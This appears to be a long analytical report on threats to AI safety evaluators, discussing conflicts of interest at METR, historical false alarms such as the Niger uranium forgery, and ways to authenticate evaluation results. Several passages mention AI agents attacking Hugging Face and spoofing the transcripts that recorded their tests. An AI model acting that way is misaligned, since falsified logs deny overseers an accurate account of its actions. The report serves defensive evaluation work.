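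METR's critics sometimes treat shared funding as proof of coordination, when it is only a good reason to look for influence. David Sacks's claim of a billion-dollar plot relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced much of the money for AI safety groups to a few donors. Roytburg (2025) points out in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Weiss-Blatt's map covers hundreds of separate organisations, which use similar language but do not necessarily act together. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks.

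### The weaknesses that critics can use

METR's critics can point to real personal ties between evaluators and AI companies, and a hostile campaign could use these ties without inventing anything. Few people know enough about advanced AI to test it well, and many of them have worked together, lived together or married. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field had always been small and close-knit, and that people from the companies were well suited to judge the models. Both points are true, but they also mean that a critic who looks for a personal connection between an evaluator and a company will usually find one.

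Staff move in both directions between AI companies and the organizations that evaluate them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found that one of the people who assessed Anthropic for METR before the company's stock market launch was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The Forum's checklist covers only whether evaluators work for the company at the same time, so the correct answer was "No". Most readers would want to know about the talks before deciding how far to trust the assessment, and METR, to its credit, had disclosed them itself. Bak-Coleman also names a METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI and then worked on a report evaluating OpenAI's models.

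METR cannot easily avoid hiring from the AI industry. Beth Barnes, its founder, has written that judging the companies' increasingly complex safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work for those companies, so METR has to compete with them for staff. An evaluator that refused to hire anyone from the industry would have fewer conflicts of interest but would probably miss more problems.

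Other evaluators have similar ties. Goodfire became an outside assessor for OpenAI in November 2026, although Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, had invested in it the year before. Bak-Coleman notes that the public record does not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AISI is among METR's donors, so when the two agree, a critic can say that AISI paid METR.

Evaluators' most serious weakness is their dependence on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access, which METR used to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep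 other developers from using the information. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose the redactions, but readers could not see much of the evidence for those conclusions.

METR has nevertheless published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These reports are hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic controls METR. They do not rule out milder effects, such as softer wording, and METR admitted to some of that in its report on the Hugging Face attack.

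Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of losing control of AI is too young for outsiders to "verify" or "audit" companies' claims as if settled standards existed. Cotra also warned against relying on opaque judgement. When an evaluator's evidence is secret and its methods are new, readers have to judge its findings largely by the character and connections of the people who did the work. This makes it hard to distinguish an attack on those people from a reasonable question about them.

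## How a false alarm could lead governments to overreact

A false alarm does the most damage if a government acts on it before anyone has finished checking it. The most cited example is the forged letters about uranium that preceded the invasion of Iraq. Intelligence services had shared the letters' contents for over a year when inspectors exposed the forgery, less than two weeks before the invasion began.

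### The Niger letters

The letters described a deal, supposedly made in 2000, for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium a year. American officials read about the deal long before they saw the letters. According to a 2004 report by the US Senate Intelligence Committee, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA about it in October 2001 and sent what it called the verbatim text in February 2002. Journalists later identified the service as Italy's. A retyped text has no letterhead, stamp or signature, so the CIA could not examine it for signs of forgery.

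The CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger in February 2002, and he reported that a sale of uranium to Iraq was very unlikely. The State Department's intelligence bureau reached the same view on 1 March, partly because a French company controlled the mines. But Wilson also reported that a former prime minister remembered a businessman asking him to meet an Iraqi delegation in 1999, and some CIA analysts thought this made the story slightly more credible.

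In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies included the uranium claim in their joint assessment of Iraq's weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau called the claim "highly dubious", but its dissent appeared about 60 pages away from the passage on uranium. That month the CIA also persuaded the White House to remove the claim from a speech by President George W. Bush.

Rocco Martino, who had worked for Italian intelligence, offered the letters to a journalist, Elisabetta Burba. Her editor told her to take them to the American embassy in Rome, which received them on 9 October. A State Department analyst soon noticed that one of the papers had a "funky" stamp, and in January he told colleagues that the uranium agreement was probably a hoax. The CIA left its copies unexamined in a vault. On 28 January 2003 Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Iraq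 "recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa".

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors were then working in Iraq, received the letters from the United States on 4 February. One, dated October 2000, bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. An IAEA official said that anyone using Google could have found some of the mistakes. The agency also compared the letters with genuine correspondence from Niger and consulted outside experts. On 7 March its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

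The check took about a month but started almost 16 months after the first report. A minister who hears from an ally that AISI has found something alarming, but sees only a summary, would be in the same position as the CIA in 2002.

### How much the letters mattered

The invasion began on 20 March 2003, thirteen days after ElBaradei spoke. It would very probably have happened without the letters. Bush's government also accused Iraq of having chemical and biological weapons, and its nuclear case relied heavily on aluminium tubes that it said were for enriching uranium. Congress authorised the war within two days of the letters' arrival in Rome. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, left the uranium claim out of his February presentation to the Security Council. Iraq already had hundreds of tons of uranium under IAEA seal.

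The forgery still had some influence, because its contents had entered the October assessment through the earlier reports. Its effect on the British claim is disputed. A British review under Lord Butler concluded in 2004 that the claim was well-founded and rested on separate intelligence about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999. The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. By then the White House had conceded that the sentence should not have been in Bush's speech.

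Nobody has established who forged the letters. The FBI concluded in 2005 that the motive was probably money. If so, the forger may never have intended to influence a war, and the letters mattered because they suited a government already looking for arguments for war.

### The hijacked account

A false statement can move a market within minutes. At 4:11 pm on 9 January 2024, someone used the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to announce falsely that the agency had approved the first exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin directly. Bitcoin's price rose by more than $1,000. About 15 minutes later, the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, wrote from his own account that the agency's account had been compromised, and the price then fell by more than $2,000.

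The hijackers had taken control of the phone number linked to the account. The SEC had also switched off the account's second login check six months earlier, after staff had trouble getting in. An Alabama man who helped them went to prison for 14 months.

Traders who checked the source would have found the SEC's real account. The news was also plausible, since the SEC had to decide on the funds by the next day, and it then approved them. A false post from AISI's account would be similarly hard to doubt if it appeared when people were expecting a result. Traders might act on it at once, as some apparently did on the Claude Mythos leak, but a government usually has more time and can wait for a denial.

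### The Chinese ship

Military operations allow less time. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported one such case for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to board the ship.

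*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) relays CNN's report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo list, then used AI to write up the result. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

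One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war". The claim about war may be an exaggeration, because the account depends on four anonymous sources and China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Feng's article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, and quotes Chinese academics rather than officials.

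Nobody is reported to have deceived the analyst, so this was an error rather than disinformation. But a forger could try to cause the same error by planting false shipping records where a chatbot would find them. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns of a related problem, that AI could give leaders false confidence in the information behind decisions about nuclear weapons. A fluent report that combines several sources can look better supported than any one of them.

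### The nuclear winter claim

People sometimes cite nuclear winter as a false alarm that a hostile government created. The theory is that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would block sunlight and cause famine. Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, claimed that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had promoted the idea to stop NATO from putting new American missiles in Western Europe. The journalist Pete Earley published the claim in *Comrade J* (2008).

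Historians doubt Tretyakov's account because the nuclear winter theory has a well-documented scientific origin. Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much smoke a nuclear war would produce in a 1982 paper, and the American group that made the theory famous had previously studied dust storms on Mars and the effects of asteroid impacts. Tretyakov's account was also second-hand. The timing casts further doubt on it, because the American group announced its results only weeks before the first missiles arrived in late 1983.

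Soviet officials did use the nuclear winter theory in propaganda once it existed. That has no bearing on whether it is correct, and scientists still disagree about how severe the cooling would be.

### When to act and when to wait

A simple calculation shows what a check is worth. All of the numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose a government obtains a leaked document that describes a dangerous AI model, and officials think there is a 20% chance the document is genuine. They can have it checked by a method that passes 95% of genuine documents and 10% of forgeries.

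Out of 1,000 such leaks, 200 would be genuine and 800 forged. The check would pass 190 of the genuine leaks and 80 of the forgeries, so a leak that passes has about a 70% chance of being genuine (190 out of 270). It would fail the other 10 genuine leaks and 720 forgeries, so a leak that fails has about a 1% chance of being genuine (10 out of 730).

Whether 70% is high enough to act on depends on the costs. Let C be the cost of acting needlessly, and L the loss that action would avoid if the leak is genuine, after subtracting the cost of the action itself. If p is the probability that the leak is genuine, acting has an expected benefit of pL and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Acting is better than doing nothing when the benefit is larger:

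pL > (1 − p)C, which gives p > C / (C + L)

If withdrawing a safe model would cost $1 billion, and withdrawing a dangerous one would avoid a loss of $9 billion, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Acting on the unchecked leak would then be better than ignoring it, because 20% is above the threshold. If the two amounts were swapped, the threshold would be 90%, and even a document that passed the check would not justify acting. Boarding a nuclear power's ship could be a decision of this kind, where acting on a false alarm would do more harm than ignoring a real one.

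The government can also wait for the check and act only if the document passes. Waiting has its own cost, because a genuine danger may do harm in the meantime. Call that harm D. Waiting is better than acting at once when:

0.72C > 0.01L + 0.19D

The left side is the saving from the 72% of cases in which the check exposes a forgery. The right side covers the 1% of cases in which a genuine document fails the check and the 19% in which one passes but the government acts late. With the same costs as before, waiting is the better choice as long as D is less than about $3.3 billion. If the $9 billion loss would build up evenly over ten days, the government can wait a little over three and a half days.

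| Choice | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Ignore the leak | $0 |
| Act at once | $1.00 billion |
| Wait one day for the check | $1.46 billion |
| Wait five days for the check | $0.78 billion |

A forger therefore has a reason to make the danger look immediate, and can also make the forgery more likely to pass the check. If half of forgeries passed, a pass would raise the probability that the warning is genuine to only about 32%.

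Officials can also mistakenly count the same evidence twice. A second check that was equally good and fully independent would raise the probability from 70% to about 96%. But if two intelligence services have both read the same forged letters, the second service's report leaves the probability at 70%. Officials can't tell these two situations apart unless they know where each service got its information.

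Real officials have to guess all of these numbers, and people who fear AI will choose a much larger L than people who sell it. If two officials wrote down their guesses, they could at least see whether they disagree about the document or about the costs.

### Genuine but disputed evidence

The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows how little time a government may give a company to comply. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a company source as saying that the government called at 1 pm on 12 June and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The formal letter followed at about 5:30 pm, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

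Anthropic said that it had watched a demonstration in which the bypass found a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Fortune (2026) reported that officials were unconvinced and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. The privacy professionals' association IAPP, citing Politico, reported that the officials felt they had "proof".

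Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the danger down, but others agreed. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

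The government's case is harder to assess because it published so little. According to Spencer Fane, Amazon's researchers had used the bypass to produce working demonstrations of attacks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that other companies had also given warnings. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, wrote that officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. One official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" was to blame, Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

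Nobody doubted that Amazon's report was authentic, so checking its authenticity would not have settled any of this. A government that checks only whether a report is authentic can still overreact to it, because an authentic report may not describe a serious danger. In the worked example, p was the chance that the leak was genuine, and the calculation assumed that a genuine leak described a serious danger. If only half of genuine leaks do, a document that passes the authenticity check has about a 35% chance of justifying action, rather than 70%.

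A forger might have found this episode hard to imitate, because officials could talk to Amazon and Anthropic. But 90 minutes gives a company very little time to show that a report is wrong, especially one it has not seen. The order was also disruptive, because Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. The restrictions also set a precedent, since the German broadcaster DW reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

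The government lifted the controls less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the government's approach volatile and argued that it undercut safety efforts around the world. The quick reversal limited the damage, though. A temporary restriction usually has a lower C than a permanent one, so a government can reasonably impose it on weaker evidence, provided it keeps checking and is willing to admit a mistake.

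### An invented breakthrough

An AI race set off by a false alarm would be much harder to reverse. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that more than 1,300 AI workers had called for the United States to slow down, and that others, including some in the Trump administration, had replied, "What about China?" They feared losing a lead that they put at roughly six months. A forged memo that appeared to show a Chinese laboratory had secretly closed the gap would support that fear, and could persuade a government to cut back safety tests or tighten controls on chip exports.

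Americans have overestimated a rival in this way before. In the late 1950s, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Even after this correction, the United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though Khrushchev's boasts were not the only reason.

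A claim about a secret Chinese model would be harder to check than one about missiles, because satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its models can do. CAISI can't test a Chinese model without access to it. A denial from Beijing would hardly help, since China would probably deny the claim even if it were true. A false claim could also become true if the United States sped up AI development in response and Chinese laboratories did the same.

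### Slow responses and false reassurance

Governments do not always overreact, and in 2026 they were often slow to react to real incidents. In August, a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office was still arguing that the federal government "cannot be passive". It also objected to the secrecy of the June order. California decided that the attack fell outside its reporting law, and the European Commission sent questions. The Straits Times reported that President Trump and some of his allies still opposed drastic limits on AI in September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could escape human control.

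The government probably issued the June order quickly because the concern fell under its existing power over exports and involved a company it had already quarrelled with. No equally obvious power covered an American company whose test agents had attacked another American company. Governments may therefore be most likely to overreact to an alarm when it confirms what officials already believe and they already have the power to act on it. Officials should check such alarms most carefully, although they will probably feel the least need to.

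False reassurance can be as harmful as a false alarm. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but some respected Western scientists found the official story plausible, and Soviet doctors defended it on a visit to the United States in 1988. The infected-meat story helped protect an illegal weapons programme for 13 years, until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. In 1994 researchers showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

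A forged AISI report that cleared a dangerous model could work in the same way. In the worked example, the government should act if it puts the probability of danger above 10%, so a forgery that lowered its estimate from 20% to 5% would stop it from acting. That mistake would cost $9 billion if the danger was real, compared with $1 billion for a needless withdrawal. The forgery would also be less likely to be checked than a false alarm, because a government that withdraws a model hears immediately from the company and its customers, while nobody may complain about a dangerous model left on sale until something goes wrong.

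## Proving that a document or result is genuine

An evaluator can deny writing a forged report, but people who already distrust it will not believe the denial. Several technical methods let outsiders check whether a document came from the evaluator and whether anyone has changed it. Newer methods can show that a particular model produced a particular test result, even if the model and the questions stay secret.

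### Digital signatures

An institute that wants to sign its reports creates two linked keys, which are very long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a report, the institute's software computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one character. It uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file.

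A forger could copy AISI's logo and layout, but not its digital signature. A missing signature would be strong evidence of forgery only if AISI signed everything it published. Otherwise, the forger could claim that the fake was one of the unsigned reports. Signatures also don't help much with screenshots and quotations, because a signature can only be checked against the whole file.

Software developers already use signatures widely. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) describes how the main online library of Python code links each signed package to the project that produced it. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, has a format for signing AI models in which the signature covers a list of hashes, one for every file in the model. Google (2025) said it was helping to set up a group to extend model signing to evaluation results.

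Signing has a drawback for anyone who might be hacked. Most large email providers sign outgoing messages automatically, mainly to fight spam, and a thief can often use the signature to prove that a stolen message is real. Signatures would not have helped much with the European Medicines Agency's stolen emails, because the individual emails were authentic.

### Publishing a hash before a leak

A safety institute can use a cryptographic commitment to fix the content of a document it wants to keep confidential. For example, an institute that finishes a confidential report on 3 March could generate a random 256-bit number, add it to the front of the report, and publish only the hash of the result.

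In June, a website publishes what it says is the report. In this version, a model broke into a test network in nine runs out of ten, but the original says two. The institute then releases the original and the random number, and anyone can make three checks:

1. Join the number to the original and compute the hash. It matches the one from March, so the institute did not write or edit this text after the leak.
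2. Do the same with the leaked version. The hash is different, so this is not the text that the institute fixed in March.
3. Compare the two versions line by line to find the changes.

The checks work if the institute uses a modern hash function such as SHA-256 or SHA-3, for which nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

Without the random number, people might be able to guess the report. Suppose it were a standard form in which only three things varied: the number of successful runs out of 12, a cost of up to $1,000 in whole dollars, and a date within one year. There would be 13 × 1,000 × 365, or about 4.7 million, possible reports. An ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes and see which one matched the published hash. The random number multiplies the possibilities by about 10⁷⁷.

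Most reports contain too much text to guess, but the random number also protects against theft. If the hash didn't include it, someone who stole the report could hash the text and show a newspaper that the result matched the institute's commitment, which would authenticate the leak. Including the number prevents this as long as the institute stores it separately from the report.

Releasing the whole original may do as much damage as the leak. The institute can avoid this by hashing each page with a different random number and publishing a single hash of the list of page hashes. It can later release the list, the disputed page and that page's random number, and keep the other pages secret. An evaluator that had promised a company confidentiality would then need permission for only one page.

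These methods can't prove that no other embarrassing document exists. The institute might have written a second report, with nine successful runs, and never published a hash of it, or it might have published hashes of both reports and revealed only the harmless one. The leaked version might even be a genuine early draft. The institute can reduce these suspicions by numbering the hashes it publishes and eventually accounting for each one, so that outsiders can see how many of the hashed documents it has never revealed, although they still can't count documents it never hashed.

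### Anthropic's ledger and public timestamps

Anthropic uses commitments for security flaws that its models find in other people's software, because publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it would help attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes of their reports and promised to reveal the contents later. They pointed out that a commitment proves nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty".

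Anthropic's public ledger contained 7,349 hashes by 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how anyone can recompute a hash once the details are public. The listed contents include no random number to prevent guessing, though the technical descriptions are probably too specific to guess. Anthropic never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding.

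Outsiders have used the ledger to check on the company. In June, the security firm VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed a 90-day deadline without being revealed. Carlini and colleagues had allowed up to 135 days, so the findings were not necessarily late.

The ledger's weak point is its dates. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the hash. The institute in the example has the same problem if its own website is the only evidence for 3 March.

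A public timestamp log can solve this. An independent operator keeps a list of hashes that can only grow. In a simple version, the operator hashes each day's entries together with the previous day's code and publishes the result as the new code. Changing an old entry would change every later code, so anyone who had saved one would notice. Web browsers rely on similar logs to catch false website certificates. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends one for grant decisions made with AI, so that applicants could check that nobody had changed a result after they disputed it.

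A log entry proves that a hash existed by a certain date. It does not show who wrote the document or whether the document is much older. A dishonest log operator could also show different lists to different people, who would find out only if they compared the daily codes.

Evaluators could use timestamps well before any leak. An evaluator that chooses its tests in advance, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4, can prove that it did so by logging a hash of its test plan. It could do the same with its results on the day testing ends, which would protect it until it publishes them.

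### Content credentials

Content credentials are signed records attached to images, video and audio. They show which device or program made a file and how people have edited it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the standard for these records. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee.

The BBC and the Canadian broadcaster CBC attach credentials to some of their material, and OpenAI attaches them to the images and videos its models generate, according to the encyclopaedia article *Content Credentials*. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports that Sony has built them into a professional video camera. Only devices and programs that have passed C2PA's conformance tests can now make signatures that count as trusted, according to Kaptur (2026).

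An authentic video with a valid credential may still show someone lying. The World Privacy Forum notes that C2PA does not aim to determine directly whether content is trustworthy. C2PA's core standard also no longer identifies the publisher. Quinn (2025) explains that C2PA removed references to people and organisations in January 2024, and that a separate standard now covers them. At a meeting of IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, a representative of several media industries called C2PA alone "insufficient" for this reason. IPTC has since started a list of certificates that belong to real news organisations.

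The signing device can also fail. A flaw in a Nikon camera let people combine false images with real photographs and still get a valid signature, and Nikon had to revoke its certificates.

Credentials could help expose a faked video of an institute's director announcing a result if the institute's real videos always carried them. They would have done little about the 2026 clips of a robot running from the police. Most genuine videos have no credentials, so their absence proves almost nothing. People can also usually remove credentials by taking a screenshot or filming the screen.

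### Signed test logs

An evaluator can sign the record of a test as well as the report about it. InferenceBench's *The signed envelope* describes a signed file that links each result to the exact version of the model, the hash of the test data, the settings and the hardware. Anyone who later changed a score in the file from 39% to 93% would invalidate the signature. Akka's *Signed evidence* and insidellms' *Verifiable Evaluation* describe similar tools.

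*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the evaluation services of the largest providers (Amazon, Google and OpenAI) in September 2026 and found that none of them signed their results.

Signing a log does not show that the test took place, because a forger can sign an invented log with their own key. An honest evaluator can also sign a false log without knowing it. Signing the transcripts that OpenAI's agents spoofed, for example, would only have preserved the false content. The recording software should therefore run where the model cannot reach it and sign each entry as it arrives.

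### Tests in secure hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed a way to show that a test really ran. They used an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that not even the computer's owner can read it. The test works as follows:

1. The enclave starts, and the hardware signs a hash of the software it has loaded. The signing key is one that only the manufacturer's hardware holds.
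2. The evaluator and the developer check that this hash belongs to the software they agreed on. The evaluator then sends in the encrypted test, and the developer sends in the encrypted model.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score, with a signed statement that links it to the hashes of the model and the test.
4. The statement goes into a public log.

Neither side sees the other's secrets, and outsiders can check the statement without seeing either. They must trust the hardware manufacturer, and a flaw in the enclave could expose both the model and the test.

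Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, which they compressed to fit into the enclave's memory. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), 48 times the $0.12 it cost to run the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but its table shows that this applies to a processor without the enclave. The enclave was also about 110 times slower than the graphics chip. The researchers expected a version on secure graphics chips to cost as little as five times the normal price.

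*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 test of a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave that included an Nvidia H100, a graphics chip for data centres. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, used secret prompts on subjects such as weapons and self-harm, and Singapore's safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. In 2024, AISI and Anthropic had tried an earlier version with only GPT-2, an old and tiny model, and five rows of data.

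The Google test required more trust than the system is designed to require. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of it. Google also supplied the cloud service that signed and checked the enclave's statement. The paper puts the computing overhead at under 5%, but this figure comes from Nvidia and was not measured in the test. Legal agreements and code reviews were a bigger obstacle than computing. The largest models are also too big for one chip, and Trask and colleagues have not yet run the system across many chips.

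An enclave can prove that a model with a certain hash got a certain score, but the company could sell its customers a different model. Schnabl and colleagues propose serving customers from an enclave too, so that each reply comes with proof of which model produced it. Ansari found no sign that Amazon, Anthropic, Google or OpenAI offered this through their ordinary services, and attributed this more to the companies' product decisions than to missing technology.

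### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer. It lets a developer show that a model with a certain published hash gave certain answers to the test questions, without revealing the model's weights. The developer's computer turns every step of the model's calculation into equations. The proof then shows that the equations hold at random points that the developer could not choose, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

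*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied cryptographic proofs to evaluations. Anyone could check a proof in seconds, but making one was slow. For a small language model with 250,000 parameters, proving the single step that produces one token took 46 minutes.

Later systems are far faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the reported proving times of several, including zkLLM from 2024. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a newer system and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve. The researchers used different hardware and proved slightly different things, so the times are only roughly comparable.

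| System | Model size (parameters) | Time to make a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400.7 billion, with 16 billion used per token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

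Sable's proof cost 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. Because it doesn't hide the weights, it suits models that anyone can download. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides them, but by default each of its proofs checks only one token of the reply.

Other researchers have accepted weaker guarantees to save time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) scaled to a 70-billion-parameter model, in a single run, by proving only a sample of its layers. If someone had tampered with one of 80 layers, a random sample of eight would include it only 10% of the time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also relies on spot checks, which take about 12 milliseconds to verify. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer to what an evaluator needs because the auditor chooses the inputs. However, its times for models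 of up to 13 billion parameters are estimates, calculated by adding up separate measurements on artificial data.

In September 2026, Ansari rated zero-knowledge proofs as still needing research, partly because they take so much computing, and found no major provider that offered them. Sable appeared two months later, so the rating may already overstate the computing needed, but two other problems remain.

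First, the proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, while models normally use approximate decimals. Sable therefore proves the output of a converted model. On one set of texts, the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. Two other converted models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests, so the difference may matter little for multiple-choice questions. It could matter more in a long hacking test, where one different command can change the steps that follow.

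Second, a proof covers only what the model wrote, not what happened as a result. In a test like Zero Energy, it could show that the model issued certain commands, but not that the simulated network responded as recorded in the log. The evaluator would need to prove that separately, perhaps by running the network in an enclave.

### Repeat tests, trustees and joint exercises

A second evaluator with access to the same model can repeat a test. This can show that a result is correct, whereas a signature shows only who reported it. The two evaluators should agree beforehand on how closely their results must match, because a hostile reader could present a chance difference, such as nine successes against seven, as proof that someone lied. If a model's true success rate is 80% and each evaluator makes ten runs, their totals will differ by two or more about 39% of the time.

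The second evaluator must also be independent. If it uses the first one's software, it will repeat any mistake in that software. If both depend on the same company for access, critics can distrust both for the same reason.

When a test cannot be repeated, a trusted third party such as a court officer or a university could hold the transcripts. If a supposed transcript leaked, the trustee could compare it with the original and announce whether the two matched, without publishing instructions for an attack. The evaluator should publish a hash of the transcripts when it hands them over, so that nobody can accuse the trustee of changing them. But the trustee would be another target for thieves, and could not tell whether the evaluator had handed over everything.

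Government institutes already test models together. AISI reports that their international network has ten members, including the UK, the United States, Japan and the European Union. The network published its third joint exercise in July 2025. The exercise covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

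The joint exercises are meant to improve testing methods, but they could also help authenticate findings. If someone forged a joint result, several governments could deny it, and a government that wanted to hide a real one would need the others to stay quiet. China is not a member, though, so the Chinese government might not see a joint finding about a Chinese model as independent.

### Stolen keys and unchecked signatures

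Someone who steals an institute's private key can sign a forgery that passes every check, much as the hackers who took over the SEC's account could post from it. The institute can cancel a stolen key, but only after it notices the theft. A forger would need to use a signing key only once, and METR took three weeks to discover that someone was using its stolen access key.

Some signing systems reduce the risk from stolen keys by creating a new key for each signature and discarding it soon after. If every signature must also appear in a public log, the institute can check the log for signatures it did not make. A thief who broke into the account that requests the keys could still sign a forgery, but the institute could find it in the log.

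A valid signature proves who signed a report, not that the report is true. If an institute signs a report with a mistake in it, the signature is still valid. A secure enclave can also prove that a model scored zero on a badly designed test, and a company could advertise that score as proof of safety.

Most people will never check a signature or compute a hash. Trask and colleagues hope that attested tests will one day have a simple symbol like the padlock that browsers show for secure websites. Until then, journalists, officials and rival evaluators will do most of the checking. Any one of them can expose an altered file, but only if they check it before repeating the claim. An institute could make this easier with a web page where anyone can upload a document and see whether it is genuine, although a forger could copy that page too.

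## Answering false claims in public

Few people will check a digital signature, so an evaluator also has to answer a forgery publicly. It can correct a false claim after people have seen it, or warn them beforehand, which psychologists call prebunking. The evidence for correction is stronger, and some experiments suggest that warnings make people doubt true reports too.

### Corrections

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) gave people a one-sided article on economics that ChatGPT had written. The article swayed readers whether the byline named a person or ChatGPT. Some participants first read a warning that explained why AI-written text can be biased or false. The warning lowered their general trust in such text but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article's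 claims did reduce its influence, and the warning and correction together eliminated it.

If an institute answered the forged memo from the "Centre for Model Assurance" only by exposing the centre as a front, many readers would probably still believe the memo. Discrediting the source may not even strengthen a warning. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026) found no such benefit in warnings about faked videos.

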